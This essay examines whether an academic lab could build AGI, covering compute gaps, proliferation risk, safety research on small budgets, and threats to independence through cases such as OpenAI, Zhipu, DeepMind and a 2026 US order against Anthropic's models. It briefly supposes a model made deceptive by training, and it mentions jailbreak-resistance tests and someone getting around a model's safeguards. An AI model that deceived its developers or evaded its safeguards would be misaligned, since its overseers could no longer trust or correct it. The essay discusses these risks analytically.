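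The growth in compute could slow. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that five large technology companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest spenders to announce a cut within six months. A cut would slow the widening gap between these companies and an academic lab, but the lab would still need many times more chips to catch up.

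Building AGI might be too expensive even for a rich government. Leicht concludes in *The Moonshot* that no country other than the United States and China could pay to build frontier AI alone. He suggests a coalition starting with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He also points out that some companies near the frontier are struggling, and that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. If a company with billions of dollars can't easily keep up, a university using existing methods almost certainly can't.

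### A new idea instead of more compute

Supporters of academic AI can reply that reaching AGI may take a new idea rather than a bigger computer. Jakob Foerster's lab at Oxford is working on that assumption. Universities have a good record of producing such ideas, since academics developed the neural networks that companies later scaled up.

There is also some evidence that clever methods can replace compute. Stanford HAI reports that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B did about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to better selection of its training data. However, it matched Grok 4 only on some tests, and the difference in parameters doesn't mean it took 90 times less compute to train.

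Companies have produced many of the most important recent ideas. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2024, OpenAI released the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. Universities have contributed too, but companies have usually been quick to copy their ideas. Berkeley researchers published a much-improved way to generate images, called diffusion, in June 2020, and OpenAI had its own version by February 2021. Stanford researchers published a simpler way to train models on human preferences in May 2023, and the French company Mistral was using it by December. The company AI21 took less than four months to build a commercial model around Mamba, a university-designed alternative to the Transformer.

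Companies wanted all of these ideas, so the examples make copying look faster than it is on average. But companies would surely also want an idea that led to AGI.

The Apertus team developed new changes to the model's design and training that improved efficiency by 30–40% in smaller experiments. That's a good result for a university team, but it is tiny compared with a 74-fold difference in compute.

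A much bigger idea could still let a university build AGI first. Suppose the Oxford lab discovered a method that needed a thousand times less compute. It could then match Grok 4's training run on its 10,000 chips in about 35 hours instead of four years. If that was enough for AGI, the lab could finish before any company had read about the method. But if the method worked better at larger scale, a company with 160,000 chips could soon do a run 16 times as large in the same time. The lab would therefore have to finish its AGI before publishing the method, or keep the method secret.

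Leicht is scornful of this strategy when governments use it. He says European institutions fund speculative research that would produce results only after American companies had deployed superintelligence. His objection depends on the companies' current methods leading to superintelligence. Six-year grants are probably too slow if those methods keep working, but if they stall before AGI, a university has years to find something better, and its lack of computers matters much less.

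### If a university can afford it, so can others

If a new idea made AGI cheap enough for a university to build, thousands of companies, governments and private groups could afford to build it too, and many of them would be less careful.

Bergal worried in 2020 that a very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. She thought this was most likely if safe AGI was much harder to build, if progress depended more on software than on compute, if individuals got access to much more compute, and if organisations couldn't keep their software secret for long. A university lab with a brilliant new method would by itself come close to meeting the condition about software progress, and its habit of publishing would make the method harder to keep secret.

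The number of builders matters even if each of them is fairly safe. Suppose that a thousand groups build AGI and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

so if a university lab lowered its own risk to zero, the total would hardly change. Building a safe AGI first would help only if that system could protect people from the unsafe ones that followed. Bergal mentions a scenario in which it can't.

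She wasn't sure these scenarios deserved separate attention, and she was extrapolating from a period when small teams could often reproduce a big organisation's results with far fewer resources. Apertus is some evidence that a well-equipped public team can still stay within a couple of years of the frontier.

If AGI is still expensive when it first becomes possible, companies will build it before an academic lab can. Better methods would then lower the cost. A system that cost $5 billion to train would cost $5 million about six years later if the cost fell by a factor of 3 each year, and in less than four years if it fell by a factor of 6. A university could therefore afford AGI some years after the companies and not long before almost everyone else.

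An academic lab could escape this dilemma in a few ways. It could find a cheap method and keep it secret, though universities are bad at that kind of secrecy. One or more governments could fund a single university as generously as investors fund a company, while AGI is still too expensive for everyone else. A university could also give up on building AGI first and publish safety research that the companies can use, which would cost far less.

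### Safety work on a small budget

A shortage of money limits some kinds of safety research more than others. Most academics can run and modify models that someone else has trained, and 57% of those in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey used their chips to analyse models. This work can reveal a lot about how a model behaves. Academics find it much harder to learn why a model turned out the way it did, because they have to train it again with one thing changed.

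Khandelwal and colleagues say that academic groups often skip controlled experiments because of the cost. Their example is CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. Researchers at first credited its success mostly to one part of its training, and it took about two more years for more controlled experiments to show that they had overrated that part. A similar mistake about an AGI could be dangerous. To find out whether a certain stage of training had made its model deceptive, a lab would have to train another copy without that stage, which it couldn't do if it could barely afford one full run. It could try the experiment on small models. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four chips could train a model with a billion parameters in 18 days, but a small model might never become deceptive.

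Limited computing power could also make a lab reluctant to abandon a bad system. The Apertus team estimates that repeating its main run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, more than a third of the national machine. If a lab spent four years on a single run and then found signs of misalignment, it would have no investors to please, but discarding the model would mean losing four years of work and perhaps its turn on the supercomputer. A company with 160,000 chips would lose about three months. The lab might therefore be more tempted than the company to patch the model and hope the patch works.

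The safety tests on Apertus give a little direct evidence. Its developers checked by hand whether it would help with weapons, spread medical disinformation or make claims about private individuals. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified delaying the release. Another test measured resistance to prompts that people had written to get around a model's safeguards. The larger Apertus model scored 36.2, where lower is better, compared with 41.6 for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 10.1 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which are both about the same size. Apertus was worse at recognising subtly toxic language than all the company-built open-weight models in the comparison.

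Apertus, which a university team built with public money, was about as safe as some companies' open models and clearly less safe than others. The tests mostly checked for harmful answers. They couldn't show how the team would handle a model capable of deceiving it or breaking into other computers, because Apertus was too weak to do either.

An academic lab would need steady funding as well as enough of it, since it can't easily keep experienced safety staff if it doesn't know whether it can pay them next year. Allen and Taufer report that the share of proposals the National Science Foundation funded fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal year 2025. They also worry that researchers choose topics that attract grants over those they consider most important. If the funder of an academic AGI project mainly wanted impressive capabilities, the lab could neglect safety, as a company might.

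A lab with few chips can partly compensate by training for longer. If it reserved a quarter of its 10,000 chips for safety experiments, its four-year training run would take about five years and four months. A company that did the same with its 160,000 chips would need 120 days instead of 90. In the race models, a lab that doesn't mind losing has no reason to refuse the extra 16 months, but someone would have to keep paying for the supercomputer.

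## Whether an academic lab's independence would last

Whoever pays for a lab's supercomputer may eventually want something in return. No lab that meets the strict definition of independence has come near AGI, so nobody knows how long such a lab would stay independent. The closest evidence comes from organisations that began without some of the five ties (funding, computing power, staff, ownership and customers) and then tried to build highly capable models. OpenAI started as a non-profit and Zhipu as a university research group. DeepMind started as a private company, and its founders later spent years trying to regain some freedom from its owner.

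### OpenAI's need for money and computers

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders and announced $1 billion in pledges. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million in the first years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, Musk's donation would buy about 1,300 chips, less than a third of the number Apertus used at its peak.

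The founders soon decided that donations wouldn't be enough. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) describes evidence from OpenAI's lawyers that even Musk agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm with major investors. OpenAI created one in 2019. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied the computers, so within a few months OpenAI had ties through its funding, ownership and computing power.

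OpenAI acquired customers the following year. Fletcher and Khan call its handling of GPT-3 its most consequential commercial decision. OpenAI sold access to the model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights. It justified this on safety grounds, saying it could respond to misuse more easily, but the decision also turned the research into a valuable asset. An academic lab that kept its AGI's weights secret for safety would have a similar asset, and companies would offer to pay for access.

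OpenAI's non-profit stayed in charge on paper. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. OpenAI's Superalignment team was supposed to spend four years working on how to control very capable systems, but it lasted less than one. Fletcher and Khan report that its leaders blamed pressure from products.

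In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept control and a stake then worth $130 billion.

Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had in effect stolen a charity. He wanted both men removed and more than $100 billion paid to the non-profit. In May 2026 a jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that the time limit for claiming breach of charitable trust was three years, and that Musk planned to appeal.

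Musk lost because he sued too late, which is a warning to anyone who gives money to an academic lab on the understanding that it will stay independent. The warning holds even though Musk owns a competitor and was not a neutral defender of the charity. OpenAI changed in stages over ten years, and each stage had a reasonable explanation, so a donor would have to object early, when the change still looked harmless.

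A university would have faced the same need for computing power. It would have started with buildings and salaries already paid for, but research grants wouldn't have covered frontier training. A university also can't sell shares in itself, so the obvious way to raise the money would have been to move the project into a company.

### From a Tsinghua research group to the stock market

In 2019 members of the Knowledge Engineering Group at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu to commercialise their work. In 2022 the group and the company released GLM-130B, a language model with 130 billion parameters, which they had trained for about two months on 768 Nvidia chips. The university group was already relying on its spin-off for the computing power.

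Alibaba, Tencent and funds backed by Chinese city governments invested in Zhipu. In January 2025 the US government restricted Zhipu's access to American technology, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. A year later it raised over $500 million by selling shares to the public in Hong Kong. The project, which began in a university department, now had all five ties and possibly a military one.

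Zhipu is the most relevant of the three cases because a university group needed money and chips and formed a company to get them. It is weaker evidence about a lab determined to stay independent, since Zhipu's founders wanted to commercialise their research from the start. They could have stayed at the university and built smaller models, as most academics do, but that would not have brought them any closer to AGI.

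### DeepMind's attempt to regain its autonomy

DeepMind shows how hard it is to regain independence after a sale. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had met as researchers at University College London, founded the company in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. The sale gave DeepMind access to Google's computers and freed its founders from constantly raising money. The founders also secured an ethics board and a promise that Google wouldn't use DeepMind's technology for weapons.

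For years afterwards, DeepMind's leaders asked for a separate legal structure, similar to a non-profit's. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they thought a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. By then Google had covered DeepMind's losses for years and written off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, so DeepMind had little to bargain with. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and in 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

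Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced another change in August. Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to the Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and oversees both frontier research and the Gemini app. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links the restructuring to delayed models and senior departures. The change may mean less than it seems to, since Hassabis said he wanted more time for big-picture projects and will still advise the research teams. But the founder who had asked for autonomy no longer runs the lab day to day, and his successor is also responsible for a consumer product.

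A company can't buy a university lab the way Google bought DeepMind. But it can fund the lab, license its results or provide its computers, and after a few years the lab might be as dependent as DeepMind was. A lab that wanted guarantees of independence would need to get them in writing before it took the money, and someone other than the funder would need to be able to enforce them.

### Researchers who leave

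A lab can refuse money and still lose the people who know how its system works. Many of the people who invented the university ideas that companies copied so quickly went to companies too. Jonathan Ho, who was first author on Berkeley's diffusion paper as a doctoral student, joined Google and later co-founded Ideogram, which sells an image generator. Two doctoral students who helped lead Stanford's work on a method for training models on human preferences went to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who designed Mamba, have university posts, but Gu co-founded the start-up Cartesia and Dao is chief scientist of Together AI, a cloud company.

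Sometimes a whole project leaves the university. Berkeley students started Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by asking people to vote on their answers, as a research project in 2023. In 2025 they turned it into a company, saying this would give them the resources to improve it, and raised $100 million. The University of California's own investment office was one of the main investors, so the university helped commercialize a project whose value depended on being neutral between AI companies.

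Fletcher and Khan traced the careers of about 60 leading people across some 40 organisations in frontier AI. They found that the founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up formed by former OpenAI staff, had stayed at OpenAI for three to four years on average. Earlier figures put a careful academic lab's training run, with a quarter of its chips reserved for safety experiments, at five years and four months. If its staff left at a steady rate and stayed for an average of three and a half years, the share who remained at the end would be

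e^(−5.33/3.5) = 22%

or about three people in a team of fifteen. This probably overstates the problem, because the average covers only people who did leave, and professors with permanent posts tend to stay longer. But doctoral students and postdocs make up most university research groups, and they have to leave anyway.

Large organisations can also attract people back. Three of the researchers who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines returned together in January 2026, after about 15 months. Fletcher and Khan can't say why, but suggest OpenAI's resources may have been part of the reason.

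Even people who leave a company to work more independently tend to keep some ties to it. Jeff Dean, who had led much of Google's AI research, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific experiments. ITPro reports that Google is a founding investor and will provide the start-up's cloud computing.

Not every researcher leaves academia for a company. Yoshua Bengio stayed at the Université de Montréal for decades while most of his best-known colleagues took company jobs, and he then founded a non-profit. An academic AGI project could attract people with similar motives, but it would need many of them and would have to keep enough of them until the system was finished.

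### Taking and refusing military money

Researchers who stay at a university often have their own ties to industry. Abdalla and Abdalla's figures from 2020 show that about 48% of the computer science professors they could classify had received no money directly from Big Tech. As a rough estimate, the chance that none of five such professors picked at random had taken any would be 0.48⁵, or under 3%. A lab could choose its professors carefully, but it would be choosing from the minority. The acknowledgements in conference papers, however, suggest weaker ties to industry.

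Military money is harder to count, partly because it comes through so many programmes. GCRI found military grants at some academic AGI projects, and other arrangements are larger. In 2019 MIT and the US Air Force set up a joint AI programme worth about $15 million a year, with Air Force staff working alongside the university's researchers. If a department that already depends on grants refuses such an offer, its staff and students have to find funding elsewhere.

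A few academic projects have refused military funding. The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, a non-profit linked to Reykjavik University, is home to AERA, a small project to build a system that learns as it works. The institute's ethics policy says that it will not accept military money or take part in work meant to prepare for war. It also won't collaborate with a civilian institution if military money paid for 15% or more of that institution's projects over the past five years. This rule could exclude quite a few leading American computer science departments.

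The policy seems to have held, but the institute has not faced a large temptation to break it. AERA is far from the frontier, so no army has an obvious reason to offer the institute a fortune for it. The institute also works with companies, so it has avoided only the military part of the problem.

The much larger Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023, cost about €600 million and involved hundreds of European researchers. GCRI counted it among AGI projects because its researchers wanted to simulate the brain. The European Union paid for much of it through a programme that funded only research with civil applications, so the researchers didn't have to turn down military work contract by contract under that funding. But a funder can change its rules, and in July 2025 the European Commission proposed letting its next research programme support work with both civil and military uses.

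Civilian funding doesn't guarantee that a lab's work will be used only for civilian purposes. When the US government pays for university research, its standard grant terms give it a free licence to use the resulting inventions and publications, and to let others use them on its behalf. If an American lab refused every Pentagon contract but accepted a civilian science grant, the armed forces might still be able to use parts of its system.

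### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A government that is prepared to use its legal powers can take control of a lab without a licence or a contract. In 1942 and 1943 the US Army took over atomic research at Columbia, Chicago and other universities because the government had decided it was too important to leave to the physicists. No government has taken over an AI company in that way, but the US government came closer than before in June 2026.

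Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June it received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

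The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them without a workaround. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government had heard about the problem from Amazon. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power.

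On 26 June the government let some approved American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the restrictions. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols and releases for future models. The government had also asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI did.

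The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The order shows that the government could cut off a leading model within hours, without a public hearing and over the developer's objection. It provides little evidence of how an outright takeover would go, because it was short and didn't transfer ownership.

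Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a fair process based on technical facts. Someone who thinks builders can't be trusted might find the episode reassuring, because if the government had been right about Fable, people would have needed it to act quickly.

The same order would have hurt a university more. More than half of new American doctorates in computer science go to people on temporary visas, so a rule against foreign nationals could remove most of the team that built the system and understood its faults. A company with thousands of employees could at least reassign the work.

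Universities have one legal advantage, because American export rules exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. But a lab that kept its AGI's weights secret, as good security requires, would probably lose the exemption for those weights. It would then be in much the same position as Anthropic, with less money to spend on lawyers.

### Whether independence needs a product

Commercial success can sometimes protect a builder from the state. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. The label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and stop other government contractors from working with it. Anthropic refused, and at about the same time its Claude app reached the top of Apple's App Store. Fletcher and Khan suggest that Anthropic's principles and its market may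 be more compatible than critics had assumed, though they aren't sure whether it acted on principle, for publicity or to get a better deal.

An academic lab would have no paying customers, so cutting its ties to companies would make it more dependent on its government.

Fletcher and Khan draw a similar conclusion from the whole industry. They argue that alternatives to the dominant way of building AI succeeded when they could align with a commercial opportunity, stalled when they needed long-term institutional protection or public coordination, and failed or were absorbed when others could copy what made them distinctive. An academic AGI lab would need long-term protection, and it would publish papers whose ideas anyone could copy.

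Their method makes this result look stronger than it is. They start with the dominant AI products and work backwards to the decisions that led to them, and all five of their main cases are companies. Such a study would be unlikely to include an alternative that survived for years without a popular product. Apertus, which still runs on public funding, is one small example.

The study is more convincing on why alternatives fail. OpenAI's safety team needed protection from product deadlines and didn't get it. Fletcher and Khan also say Anthropic correctly saw how commercial pressure had changed OpenAI, then took up to $8 billion from Amazon because it would otherwise have fallen behind. If people who had left OpenAI over this problem couldn't avoid it, a university that wanted to stay at the frontier would need some protection that they lacked.

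### Endowments, charters and public computers

An endowment is the most obvious protection, since a lab that lives on its own investments doesn't have to please anyone. The problem is size. Suppose that the lab needed the 160,000-chip cluster from the earlier example and replaced its $4.8 billion worth of chips every four years. That is $1.2 billion a year. Universities usually spend about 5% of an endowment each year, so the lab would need

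$1.2 billion / 0.05 = $24 billion

for chips alone. That is more than two fifths of Harvard's endowment, which is the largest of any university, and donors have restricted most of Harvard's money to other purposes.

Wealth seems to help a university resist a government, but not reliably. In 2025 the US government froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's research grants. Harvard sued, and a federal judge ruled in its favour that September, although the government appealed. Columbia University, which also has a large endowment, agreed to pay more than $200 million to settle its own dispute and recover its grants. In the same year Congress raised the tax on the investment income of the richest universities to as much as 8%. An endowment can pay for a court case and a year or two without grants, but only if the university's leaders are willing to spend it that way.

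The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could spend 5% of its $130 billion each year, which would provide $6.5 billion, enough to fund a frontier lab. But its wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares, so it has a financial interest in the company doing well. An academic lab that spun off a company and funded itself from the shares would have the same conflict of interest.

A lab could easily adopt a charter that forbids it to sell its system, accept military customers or hand the project to a company. OpenAI's history suggests that such rules are weak if only insiders or donors can enforce them. Public officials have done better. OpenAI planned to end its non-profit's control of the business but abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. SFist describes months of tense negotiations with California's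 attorney general before the restructuring. In the resulting compromise, the non-profit kept control but investors got a much more normal company. A university lab's charter would probably need a similar outside enforcer, because trustees who write a rule can usually rewrite it when money runs short.

A lab with an enforceable charter would still need chips, and public supercomputers would supply them without giving a company any influence over the lab. Fletcher and Khan think governments should treat advanced AI somewhat like a public utility once society depends on it, with guaranteed access and protection against arbitrary withdrawal. Existing programmes offer researchers access to supercomputers, but rarely for long enough to build an AGI.

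Government funding for computers can disappear quickly, as it did in Britain. In 2023 the government announced a national supercomputer in Edinburgh that would cost about £800 million. A new government shelved the project in August 2024, saying that its predecessor had never set aside the money, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A research group that had planned a four-year training run on that computer would have lost the machine and got it back within a year, for reasons unrelated to the group's work.

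Several governments could share the cost, as Canada and Germany are doing with LawZero. That would protect the lab's funding better than its access to computing power, because the government of the country where the chips are could still order the lab to stop.
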